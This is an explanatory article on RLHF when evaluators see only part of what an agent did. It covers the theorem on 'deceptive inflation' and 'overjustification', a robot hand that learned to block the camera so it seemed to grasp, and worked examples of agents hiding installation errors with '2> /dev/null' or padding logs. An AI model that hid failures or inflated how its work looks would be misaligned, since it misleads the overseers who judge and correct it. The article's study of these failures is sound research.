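# Reinforcement learning from human feedback when evaluators see only part of what an agent did

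## How human feedback trains an agent, and what the evaluator does not see

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an artificial intelligence system to maximise a score learned from people's judgments of its behaviour. It suits tasks in which people can recognise good work but cannot write a formula for it, and it is best known for its use in chatbots. A language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the web, and RLHF is part of the "post-training" that follows. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the tool most closely associated with the rapid progress of post-training. People still supply judgments for this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve the company's models.

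The judgments come from evaluators, who may be people or other models, and they often see only part of what they judge. An agent, a system that takes many actions towards a goal, may open files, run commands and read web pages before it replies. The evaluator may see only a log, a summary or the reply. When the evaluator can't see facts that matter to how good the work was, this is called evaluator-side partial observability. Training then rewards the agent based on what the evaluator believes it did.

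### Training on comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the procedure that later work builds on. It describes training simulated robots to move and programs to play Atari games without access to the task's own score. Three processes ran side by side. In the first, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the agent's behaviour to raise a predicted reward. In the second, the system picked pairs of clips of that behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and showed them to a person, who marked one as better, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. In the third, a neural network called the reward model learned to predict those choices, and its predictions became the agent's reward in the next round.

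A reward model is needed because an agent of this kind requires hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than people can watch. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions. Contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds, and a whole experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, describes a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, and some 70 hours of simulated practice. The reward model generalizes from an evaluator's mistakes as readily as from their sound judgments.

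The process is much the same for language models. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how an annotator sees a query with two candidate answers and chooses one, the reward model turns many such choices into a numerical score, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### What the choices reveal

Some definitions make it possible to say exactly what an evaluator's choices teach. A *state* is the complete situation of the environment at one moment, and an *action* is what the agent does in it. A *policy* is the rule, learned in training, by which the agent chooses its actions; formally, it gives a probability to each action in each state. One attempt at a task produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions. If R(s) is the value, by the evaluator's own standards, of being in state s, then the *true return*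 of a trajectory is the sum

G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A policy's average true return, over all the trajectories it might produce, is J. Developers would like the policy with the highest J, but they do not know G and have to infer it.

The usual bridge from choices to returns is the Boltzmann rule, which treats the evaluator as noisy but sensitive to stakes. Faced with two trajectories whose returns are G and G′, the evaluator picks the first with probability

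P = σ(β(G − G′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β measures how consistent the evaluator is. If β = 1 and two trajectories have returns of 3 and 1, the gap is 2 and the evaluator picks the better one about 88% of the time. If the returns are equal, the evaluator picks each trajectory half the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. They fit the reward model by penalising it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the evaluator's choice. In the example with returns of 3 and 1, the penalty for a model with the correct returns is about 0.13 when the evaluator picks the better trajectory and 2.13 when the evaluator picks the worse one.

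Suppose now that the evaluator sees every trajectory whole and makes unlimited comparisons. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that the choice probabilities then fix the return of every possible trajectory up to a single added constant. The reason is that the sigmoid can be inverted. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in returns:

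G − G′ = (1/β) ln(P/(1 − P)).

If an evaluator with β = 1 prefers A to B 88% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, then A is worth about 2 more than B, and B about 1 more than C. The returns could be 3, 1 and 0, or 103, 101 and 100. Adding a constant to every return does not change which policy is best, because it raises every policy's average return by the same amount.

Comparisons of whole trajectories do not determine the reward at each step. Suppose every attempt at a task starts and ends outside a certain room, and later rewards are not discounted. A bonus of five for entering the room and a penalty of five for leaving it would cancel out in every attempt's total, so comparisons could not reveal them. They would not affect the choice of policy in that task either, because it depends only on the totals.

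Under Boltzmann noise, an evaluator errs more often when two options have closer returns, so the error rate indicates the size of the gap. A perfectly consistent evaluator would choose A over B every time, whether the gap was tiny or enormous, and would therefore reveal only the order of the options. The order is sometimes not enough to decide which policy is better. If the returns of A, B and C are 3, 1 and 0, a policy that produces A half the time and C half the time averages 1.5 and beats one that always produces B. If B's return is 2 instead, the ranking is unchanged, but always producing B is better.

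Skalse and colleagues warn that their result depends heavily on the exact form of this noise and on infinite data. Christiano and colleagues had already departed from that form in practice. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people keep making mistakes even when the difference between the options is obvious. In the interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan calls the assumption of such orderly noise generous, and Emmons, who studies partial observability, agrees. This generosity helps a critic of RLHF, because if training goes wrong even when the evaluator's errors are this orderly, those errors are not the cause.

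### Observations and beliefs

The theorem's other assumption, that the evaluator sees everything, failed in an early experiment. OpenAI's 2017 post reports that a simulated robot which was supposed to grasp items learned to put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) attributes the error to the evaluators' beliefs. They sometimes thought the hand held the ball when it was merely in front of it, and so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. They were right to reward grasping, but the flat image left out depth. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distance easier to judge. The post gives no count of how often the trick worked, so the case shows that the failure can happen but is little evidence of how common it is.

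Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this kind of case into a formal model. The evaluator receives an *observation*, the part of the trajectory that is visible, and forms a *belief*, written B: a set of probabilities over the trajectories that could lie behind the observation. The *apparent return*, G_obs, is the average of the true returns of those trajectories, weighted by the belief. Choices still follow the Boltzmann rule, but with apparent returns in place of true ones:

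P = σ(β(G_obs − G_obs′)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real grasp by the robot hand is worth 10 and a miss is worth 0. A video in which the hand covers the ball is consistent with either, and the evaluator gives a grasp a probability of 0.8. The apparent return is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, whether or not the hand has the ball. With β = 0.5, the evaluator prefers a fake grasp to a clip in which the hand plainly misses about 98% of the time, although both trajectories are worth nothing and a full view would have made the probability 50%. The evaluator also can't tell the fake from a real grasp that looks identical, so has no reason to prefer either. More comparisons of the same footage would not help. Inverting the sigmoid still works, but it recovers G_obs, so a reward model that fits the choices gives both the real and the fake grasp an 8. That reward does not favour holding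 the ball over hovering in front of it, even if hovering is easier to learn.

The agent can learn to do this by trial and error, without modeling the evaluator's mind. It can happen even when the evaluator reasons well. Emmons gave Filan the example of a robot that works in a room without a camera. A person outside may hold perfectly calibrated odds about what happens in the room and still be unable to tell whether the robot did its work well on a given day. Lang and colleagues therefore let the evaluator's belief be any probability distribution, sensible or not. They prove that, under stated conditions, a policy that is best by apparent return but not by true return must engage in deceptive inflation (looking better than it is), overjustification (giving up true return to look good), or both.

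Their everyday example is a chatbot that browses the web. ChatGPT reads online pages, and the user, who sees the answer but not the content behind it, clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An answer that reports its sources fairly can look the same to the user as one that leaves out an awkward page. In a post on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, OpenAI explained that an April 2025 update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further reward signal. Judgments based on a user's partial view can therefore affect the model's reward, though the post does not address whether mistakes about unseen web sources did so.

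### Lack of information, lack of capacity, and an agent in the dark

Evaluator-side partial observability means that whoever judges the agent sees only part of what it did. Two other problems have similar names and are easily confused with it.

An evaluator may have all the information and be unable to use it. Lang and Forré distinguish this from lack of access, using the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture. The reader can see every line but may not be competent to tell whether the argument is correct. Lack of time has a similar effect, since someone with five minutes to review a log of ten thousand lines will miss much of it even though all of it is available. For training, the effect is often the same as that of missing information, because feedback depends on what the evaluator believes, and a false belief leads to the same reward whatever caused it. In *Mitigating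 Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat an evaluator who lacks the time and capacity to assess a whole trajectory as one who observes only part of it. Emmons made a similar point about chess, where a machine that searches ten times as many positions as its opponent in effect has information that the opponent lacks, though he added that his paper proves nothing precise about limited reasoning.

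The merger is convenient in a formal model but risky when choosing a remedy. The people watching the robot hand lacked depth information, so white lines helped them. But showing every intermediate step of a proof does little for a reader who cannot follow the steps, and showing every line of a log may make things worse for a reader in a hurry.

The agent itself may also lack information, which is a separate problem. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a system that observes a user's words and clicks but not the user's goals or state of mind. The system must estimate this hidden state from the history of the interaction, using a learned and imperfect model of how the state changes. Errors in the model cause errors in the estimates, and therefore in the inferred reward. Collecting more human comparisons reduces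 the sampling error in that reward but not the error that comes from a fixed, faulty model of the environment. This literature also uses the word "belief" for the system's estimate of the hidden state, which can easily cause confusion.

When an assistant misunderstands a request but accurately reports what it did, only the assistant lacks information, and the evaluator can see the mistake and mark it down. Lang and colleagues assume the reverse, that the agent sees the full state and the evaluator does not. In practice, both may have incomplete information. Filan suggested that the results would probably extend to an agent with an incomplete view, as long as that view was finer than the evaluator's. Emmons had been thinking about such cases for later work, but the 2024 theorems do not cover them.

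### What different kinds of evidence can show

Proofs show what must follow from a given model of the evaluator, but not how often real training meets their conditions. Studies with human evaluators test whether people's approval matches the correctness of the work. These studies often limit the evaluators' time, so they provide evidence about evaluators' capacity to check the work as much as about their access to it.

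Training experiments test whether an optimisation process actually finds and exploits the gap in what the evaluator sees. They tend to use small models and purpose-built tasks. Li and colleagues, for instance, train open models of four and eight billion parameters on role-playing, web search and simulated shopping, a setting quite different from that of a commercial agent working in a company's files. Researchers can also test automated judges by showing the same judge only the final reply in one condition and every step in another. This measures how much worse the judge does with the narrower view, but not whether training would exploit it. Records of deployed agents contain false reports from real use, with real consequences, but seldom show whether a partial view during training caused them.

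## The proof that training on a partial view rewards misleading or wasteful behaviour

Lang and colleagues prove in a few lines of algebra that a policy which looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The disputes are mostly about their assumptions and their names for the two failures.

### What standard training maximises

Summed over the trajectories τ′ that might lie behind an observation o, the apparent return of a trajectory τ is

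G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | o) G(τ′).

The learning algorithm receives the evaluator's choices and fits a return function, G̃, as if the evaluator had seen everything. Inverting the sigmoid recovers differences in apparent return, so G̃ equals G_obs plus a constant. Training then searches for the policy with the highest average G̃, which also has the highest average apparent return, J_obs.

In the invented numbers for the robot hand, a real grasp returns 10 and a miss returns 0. Whenever the hand covers the ball, the evaluator gives a grasp a probability of 0.8, so the apparent return is 8. Suppose that honest attempts succeed nine times in ten and that the ball rolls into plain view when they fail. A policy of honest attempts then has a J of 9 and a J_obs of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. A policy of hovering in front of the ball has a J of 0 but a J_obs of 8, so training favours it because the evaluator never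 sees it fail.

The same problem arises with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Lang and colleagues cite a theorem by Hejna and Sadigh that a family of methods including DPO converges on a policy that maximises an implicit reward, the one that best matches the evaluator's choices. If those choices come from partial views, the implicit return is again G_obs. Lang and Forré later obtained the same result within a broader theory, in which standard RLHF amounts to assuming that the evaluator's beliefs about a trajectory match its real features.

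### Two errors and two failures

Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's mistake about a trajectory into an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

E+ = max(0, G_obs − G) and E− = max(0, G − G_obs).

A fake grasp has an E+ of 8, and a real but hidden grasp has an E− of 2. Ē+ and Ē− are the averages of E+ and E− for a policy, and a change of policy can alter them in four ways.

| | Overestimation, Ē+ | Underestimation, Ē− |
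|---|---|---|
| Error rises (misleads the evaluator) | Work looks better than it is, by a wider margin | Good work goes unseen or looks worse than it is |
| Error falls (informs the evaluator) | A fault that the evaluator had missed comes to light | Good work that the evaluator had doubted comes to light |

Raising Ē+ and lowering Ē− both lift apparent return relative to true return, so these are the changes that training can reward. Each has an undesirable form, which Lang and colleagues define by comparing a policy π with a reference policy π_ref:

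- *Deceptive inflation*: Ē+(π) > Ē+(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref).
- *Overjustification*: Ē−(π) < Ē−(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref).

Emmons illustrated both to Filan with a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Taking a needless detour through the living room with the broom, so that his parents see it while they watch television, is overjustification.

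Similarly, suppose the robot hand can hold each ball it grasps up to the camera, with a penalty of 1 for the added time and risk. The evaluator then sees exactly what happened.

| Policy | J | J_obs | Ē+ | Ē− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 9 | 7.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Attempts, then displays the ball | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hovers | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Compared with honest attempts, displaying the ball is overjustification. Hovering is deceptive inflation, but it also meets the definition of overjustification, since underestimation (Ē−) falls from 1.8 to 0 and J falls too. Underestimation disappears only because hovering leaves no good work to underestimate. Similarly, in one of Lang and colleagues' software-installation experiments, a policy that skips an installation meets both definitions. An agent can therefore meet the definition of overjustification without making an effort to inform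 the evaluator.

Both labels also depend on the reference policy, which Lang and colleagues take to be the truly best one. In a thought experiment Emmons described, one agent reads a phone book aloud and another sits idle. The idle agent leaves you ignorant of the name on page 79, but it would be odd to call it deceptive. The definitions avoid this by counting only errors about the return, and by using a reference policy that does the task rather than one that teaches as much as possible. Filan pointed out that if the best policy happens to explain a great deal along the way, a policy that explains less might still count as deceptive. Emmons agreed that other reference policies could be sensible, but said the choice changes the definition's meaning so much that the team did not want to leave it open.

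### Whether deception needs intent

The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't refer to what the agent intends or knows, though many people would say that an agent deceives only if it means to mislead. The name is based on *AI Deception* (2023), in which Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of "some outcome other than the truth". Lang and colleagues represent the false beliefs as a rise in Ē+ and the other outcome as a rise in J_obs.

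Park and colleagues accept that it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions. They argue that when the false beliefs a system causes in others regularly serve an outcome it was trained for, this is not a coincidence, and it is risky whatever the system's inner life. If a language model only plays roles, as some critics hold, it can learn to play deceptive ones.

Ward and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of deception in 2023, which Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) summarise in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*. An agent deceives someone about a proposition if it intentionally causes that person's decision, the person believes the proposition although it is false, and the agent does not believe it. This excludes accidental misleading, but intention is judged by behaviour. An agent intended an outcome if some other policy would have suited it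 equally well had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) also defines belief and intent by how an agent would adapt its behaviour.

Whether the hovering hand passes the test of intention depends on what counts as the agent. The training process and policy taken together pass, because retraining would not favour hovering if approval were guaranteed whatever the hand did, but a finished policy that merely repeats a learned movement fails, because it would carry on hovering. Ward's definition also concerns a false proposition that someone believes, whereas Lang and colleagues measure how far an estimate is off. An evaluator who gives a grasp a probability of 0.8 has not fully accepted that it happened.

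Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, also define deception by its effects, but they try to separate it from ordinary error by requiring a misleading signal that becomes more likely as it benefits the system more, recurs in similar situations, and changes what the receiver believes and does. Deceptive inflation requires less. Emmons imagined a robot that innocently opens a refrigerator door, after which a confused evaluator believes it has cleaned the whole house. He thought the definition of deceptive inflation fits ordinary usage best when the policy is produced by optimisation, which would settle on opening the door only if that earned approval.

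The theorem does not depend on how one defines deception, but calling the behaviour "deceptive" can imply more than has been proved. Deceptive inflation alone is not evidence that an agent models its evaluator, plans around oversight, or would mislead people in a different setting.

### How more information can be a fault

Correcting an evaluator's underestimate is a failure only when it makes the agent's behaviour worse overall, so the definition requires J to fall. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. If the student instead describes last week's work in great detail for the whole hour, the advisor is better informed but the time is badly spent.

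Emmons described overjustification as a tension between two things people want, not as a new danger. He accepted Filan's suggestion that the wasted effort can result from the evaluator's caution, because an evaluator who suspects hidden misbehaviour rewards an agent for proving its innocence. He also found it hopeful that the incentive to hide failures comes with an incentive to reveal successes.

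Filan suggested that someone designing the next generation of agents might consider the extra information worth the effort of producing it. This objection is fair if the true return, J, covers only the task at hand. If the evaluator also values a record that others can check, producing the record adds to J, and it is overjustification only when its drawbacks outweigh that value.

### The proof

The proof begins with a single trajectory. If the evaluator overrates it, E+ is G_obs − G and E− is 0. If the evaluator underrates it, E+ is 0 and E− is G − G_obs. If the evaluator gets it right, both are 0. In every case,

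E+ − E− = G_obs − G.

Averaging over all the trajectories that a policy produces gives

Ē+ − Ē− = J_obs − J.

Let π* be a truly best policy and π_obs the policy that training produces. Assume that π_obs does not have the highest possible J, and that π* does not have the highest possible J_obs. Then π_obs has a higher J_obs than π* and a lower J. Moving from π* to π_obs therefore increases J_obs − J, and with it Ē+ − Ē−, so Ē+ must rise, Ē− must fall, or both. If Ē+ rises, this is deceptive inflation, because J_obs is also higher. If Ē− falls, this is overjustification, because J is also lower. This result is Theorem 4.5 of Lang and colleagues' paper.

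The theorem needs the assumption about π*, which excludes ties. Suppose that honest grasps always succeed and the evaluator trusts the covered view completely. Grasping and hovering then both have a J_obs of 10. The evaluator overrates hovering by 10, but hovering is not deceptive inflation, because its J_obs is no higher than that of honest grasping. It is not overjustification either, because there was no underestimation to reduce. This case is a counterexample to the version of the theorem in the paper's appendix, which does not exclude ties.

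Li and colleagues give the result a size:

[J_obs(π_obs) − J(π_obs)] − [J_obs(π*) − J(π*)] ≥ J(π*) − J(π_obs).

The left side is how much more favourable the evaluator's average error has become, and the right side is the true return lost in training. The two sides differ by the gain in J_obs, which can't be negative. When the hand switches from honest attempts to hovering, the average error rises by 9.8, from −1.8 to 8, while the true return falls by 9. A policy that is worse than the alternative can look best only if the evaluator's error shifts in its favour by at least the difference in true return. Li and colleagues use this to work out how heavily to penalise an agent when a monitor exposes it. If a perfect verifier checks the monitor's claims, the expected penalty for a deceptive policy must exceed what that policy gains from the more favourable error.

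This algebra does not depend on how the agent was trained. Emmons thought, subject to checking the mathematics, that the same trade-off would arise in any process that maximises how good people believe the outcome to be. It would then apply to a customer who tries several agents and keeps the one whose work looks best. Only the claim that training maximises J_obs is specific to RLHF, and most of the assumptions support that claim.

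### What the result depends on

Lang and colleagues assume that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same trajectory always looks the same to the evaluator. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover a reviewer who reads a random sample of an agent's log. Suppose one trajectory looks worth 20 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2, and another always looks worth 1. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers the first trajectory only about 34% of the time, because however large its advantage in a comparison, its probability of winning can't exceed 100%. A learner that inverts the sigmoid would conclude that the first trajectory is worth less, so training would no longer maximise J_obs. The algebra still applies to any policy that has a higher J_obs and a lower J than another, but nothing guarantees that training will produce one.

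The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons. In practice, a reward model has to generalise to trajectories that nobody compared, and the returns it assigns them may differ from G_obs. This could make matters worse or better. Lang and Forré mention research on "weak-to-strong generalisation", where the hope is that a capable model's built-in tendencies will lead it towards G even when the feedback is flawed. Even with unlimited data, the theorem requires a reward model that can assign any return to any trajectory. A model that scores states one by one might be unable to represent G_obs, which may not be a sum of rewards for individual states.

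Real training does not find an exactly optimal policy either, but the central step of the proof does not require one. Lang and colleagues prove it for any two policies where one has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the other, so it could be applied to the same agent before and after a round of training. Training under partial observability can also produce a great deal of real improvement. The step does not apply when J and J_obs both rise, as they would while the robot hand was first learning to grasp.

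Real people don't follow the Boltzmann rule, but the problem with the robot hand would remain even without that assumption. Hovering and a successful grasp look identical to the evaluator, so the learned reward must score them the same, however the evaluator answers. If that reward favours a covered ball over a visible miss, hovering beats an honest attempt because it looks right every time. If it favours a visible miss, the agent will miss on purpose. No consistent way of answering makes the honest attempt the uniquely best policy. Lang and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure.

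Lang and colleagues also simplify by assuming that observations depend on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. They set aside the problem of an AI system that tells people how its actions turned out, such as one that manages someone's savings and falsely says the savings are growing. An agent's written report fits the model only if its text counts as part of the state.

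### An evaluator who knows the policy

The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly which policy had produced each trajectory and reasoned about it perfectly. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs would then equal J. Suppose a policy always covers the ball but really grasps it only half the time. An evaluator who knows this gives every clip an apparent return of 5, underrating the real grasps by 5 and overrating the fakes by 5. These errors cancel, so the policy's average score is correct. For a policy that always hovers, the same evaluator would give every clip a 0. They could also score policies correctly without watching any clips, by working out each policy's expected return.

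Emmons nevertheless told Filan that even perfectly calibrated evaluators can have problems if their view is poor enough. The two statements are compatible because beliefs that are right about one policy can be wrong about the next. The evaluator's 0.8 might be the true frequency of real grasps in the clips they were shown. But the reward model then gives every covered ball an 8, and the 0.8 is no longer accurate once the policy shifts towards hovering.

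Filan described this as an equilibrium problem, in which the evaluator's beliefs about the agent help determine which agent training produces. With the hand's three policies, if the evaluator gives a covered ball a 0.9 chance of being held, the J_obs of hovering rises to 9, and training produces an agent that never grasps. At 0.8, displaying the ball has the higher J_obs, 8.1 against 8 for hovering, and training produces an agent that spends effort proving something the evaluator could have taken on trust. Emmons said his team had considered choosing the evaluator's belief strategically to get better behaviour out of training, but had not analysed how training might reach a good equilibrium.

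### Good policies that look too good, and poor ones that look worse than they are

Knowing an evaluator's error about a single policy is not enough to tell whether that policy is the best one. Lang and colleagues show this with four actions, A, B, C and D. A looks the same as B, C looks the same as D, and the evaluator thinks the two actions in each pair are equally likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is worth 10, B 8, C 4 and D 0, but that an attempt at A produces D half the time. B is then the best choice, since attempting A averages only 5. Training also picks B, whose apparent return is 9, the average of 10 and 8. The evaluator therefore overrates the agent even though the agent is making the best choice.

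Now suppose that A is worth 10, B −20, C 6 and D 4, that A always works, and that an attempt at D occasionally turns into B. Training picks C, which looks worth 5 but is worth 6. It avoids A, which is worth 10, because A looks the same as B. The agent is better than it appears, but it is still the wrong choice. An auditor who measured only the gap between apparent and actual value would worry about the first agent and be reassured by the second. To tell which of them was trained to make the wrong choice, the auditor would also need to know what a better policy could have achieved.

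## Worked examples of hidden failures and excessive reporting

Lang and colleagues illustrate their theorem with two small tasks in which an agent installs software. The agent runs commands in a user's terminal, and the evaluator sees only a log file of their output. Both tasks are simple enough to work out by hand, including how much trust or suspicion it takes to change what training produces. They expect the same effect in much larger systems, with logs thousands of lines long.

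### A failure that leaves no trace

In Example A, the agent installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on the card. If it attempts the installation in the ordinary way, the log shows whether it succeeded or failed. The agent can also add `2> /dev/null` to the command, which discards only error messages, so the log still shows a success but not a failure.

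| What happened | What the log shows | True return, G |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |
| Attempt failed, error logged | Drivers installed, CUDA failed | −4 |
| Attempt failed, error hidden | Drivers installed | −4 − r |
| Agent stopped after the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 |

A failed attempt is worse than none because it may break something else on the computer, as Emmons explained to Filan. The penalty r is how much worse the evaluator considers a failure when the agent hides it.

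A hidden failure and a decision to stop produce the same log. Let p_H be the evaluator's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers. The apparent return of that log is

p_H(−4 − r) + (1 − p_H) × 1 = 1 − p_H(5 + r).

Suppose that the installation succeeds half the time, r is 1 and p_H is 0.5. The evaluator then values the drivers-only log at 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2. Logging errors averages 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the evaluator's estimate is the same. Hiding errors actually averages 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0, but the evaluator's estimate is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5.

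| Policy | J | J_obs | Ē+ | Ē− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attempt, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors. This policy shows deceptive inflation relative to one that logs them, because hiding errors increases both the overestimation error and the apparent return.

The evaluator in this example thinks there is a 50% chance that silence conceals a failure. They still prefer silence because its expected value is −2, while a logged failure is certain to be worth −4. If β = 1, they choose the hidden failure over the logged one 88% of the time, even though the hidden one is worse.

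Hiding and logging differ only when the installation fails, so the chance of success does not affect which of them looks better. Hiding wins if the drivers-only log looks better than a logged failure:

1 − p_H(5 + r) > −4, or p_H < 5/(5 + r).

When r is 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%, so an evaluator who is 80% sure that silence means a hidden failure still rewards hiding. A hidden failure is 1 worse than a logged failure, but never having tried is 5 better. The evaluator therefore expects silence to be 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 better than a logged failure.

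A larger penalty lowers the threshold, so an evaluator who cares more about hidden failures needs less suspicion to deter them. If r is 20, the threshold is 0.2. An evaluator with a p_H of 0.1 still rewards hiding, even though its true average is −6.5, compared with 3.5 for logging. If r is 0, hiding looks better at any level of suspicion short of certainty, but it does no harm by the evaluator's own standards.

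### An attempt made in order to fail visibly

Above the threshold, training produces the policy that logs errors, which is the best policy if the installation succeeds half the time. This might suggest that evaluators should simply be suspicious.

Now suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten. Compared with stopping, a success gains 10 and a logged failure loses 5, so the agent should try only if the chance of success exceeds one in three. At one in ten, it should stop after the drivers. With r still at 1 and p_H at 0.9, the drivers-only log looks worth 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4.

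| Policy | J | J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt, log errors | 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Attempt, hide errors | 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.4 | 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4.4) = −2.86 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −4.4 |

Training selects the logged attempt, so the agent starts an installation that has a 90% chance of failing, because evaluators who see a failure no longer suspect a hidden one. Lang and colleagues regard this as a clear example of overjustification. Underestimation falls from 5.4 to 0, but the true return also falls, from 1 to −2.5.

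A trusting evaluator does no better. If p_H is 0.1, the drivers-only log looks worth 0.4, and hiding errors appears to average 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.46. Training picks hiding, although its true average is −3.4. No level of suspicion leads training to pick stopping. Stopping always gets the score the evaluator gives the drivers-only log, while a hidden attempt gets that score after a failure and 11 after a success, so the hidden attempt looks better whenever success is possible. Lang and colleagues prove that standard RLHF cannot find the best policy here for any chance of success between zero and one in three.

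The evaluator's suspicion may also be hard to correct. Once the agent has learned to make logged attempts, it no longer stops after the drivers, so the evaluator has no chance to find out that a drivers-only log can come from an agent that hid nothing.

### Quiet success and unwanted proof

In Example B, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installation prints an error if it fails and nothing if it succeeds. The agent can add a `--verbose` flag, which produces a long log that the evaluator would rather not see. If stopping after Python has a return of 1, Lang and colleagues' formulas give the following other returns.

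| What happened | What the log shows | True return, G |
|---|---|---|
| NumPy installed quietly | Python installed | 6 |
| NumPy installed with verbose logging | Python installed, then a long NumPy log | 6 − r |
| NumPy installation failed | Python installed, NumPy failed | 0 |
| Agent stopped after Python | Python installed | 1 |

Unlike in the CUDA example, the log here hides a success rather than a failure. Let p_D be the evaluator's trust, meaning the probability they assign to NumPy having been installed silently when the log mentions only Python. The evaluator then values that log at 6p_D + (1 − p_D) = 1 + 5p_D.

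If the success rate is one half and r is 1, the best policy is to attempt the installation quietly. The apparent returns depend on the evaluator's trust.

| Policy | J | J_obs if p_D = 0.9 | J_obs if p_D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt quietly | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Attempt with verbose logging | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stop after Python | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

If the evaluator is trusting, training selects the policy that stops after Python, because the agent gets most of the credit for an installation it never attempted and avoids the risk of a visible failure. If the evaluator is sceptical, training selects verbose logging, and the evaluator gets an installation attempt along with a log they didn't want.

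The quiet attempt can't win at any level of trust. It produces the same log as stopping when it works and a visible failure when it doesn't, so stopping always looks better. The contest is therefore between stopping and verbose logging. If p is the chance of success, stopping wins when

1 + 5p_D > p(6 − r), or p_D > [p(6 − r) − 1]/5.

With the numbers above, the threshold is (0.5 × 5 − 1)/5 = 0.3. If r is 4 or more, the threshold is zero or less, and training leads the agent to stop regardless of what the evaluator believes. If r is 1 and the installation always succeeds, the threshold rises to 0.8, so a more reliable agent produces verbose logs for a wider range of evaluators. Emmons told Filan that, more generally, good work that nobody can see is never the highest-scoring option in a predictable environment.

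Filan compared overjustification to costly signalling, the economists' term for giving something up to prove that one has some quality. Emmons thought the two were similar, except that in economics the person sending the signal bears the loss, while here the evaluator does. When p_D is 0.1, verbose logging raises the agent's apparent return from 0.75 to 2.5 but lowers the evaluator's true return from 3 to 2.5. In Emmons's example, a robot in a room without a camera might wash the dishes and then carry out a porcelain plate to show that it is clean, at the risk of dropping it.

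Emmons added that this extra reporting can be part of learning as well as a result of an evaluator's caution, because an agent that works out of sight may have to show what it did before anyone can give it accurate feedback. Verbose logs could then be useful early in training, but standard RLHF gives the agent no incentive to drop them later, because the logs earn the reward.

### Why neither trust nor suspicion is safe

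With r fixed at 1, the policy that training selects in each case depends on whether the evaluator is trusting. An evaluator counts as trusting if p_H is below 5/6 or p_D is above 0.3.

| Task | Best policy | Result with a trusting evaluator | Result with a suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, succeeds half the time | Log errors (J = 3.5) | Hides errors (3.0) | Logs errors (3.5) |
| CUDA, succeeds one time in ten | Stop (1) | Hides errors (−3.4) | Logs errors (−2.5) |
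| NumPy, succeeds half the time | Attempt quietly (3) | Stops (1) | Logs verbosely (2.5) |

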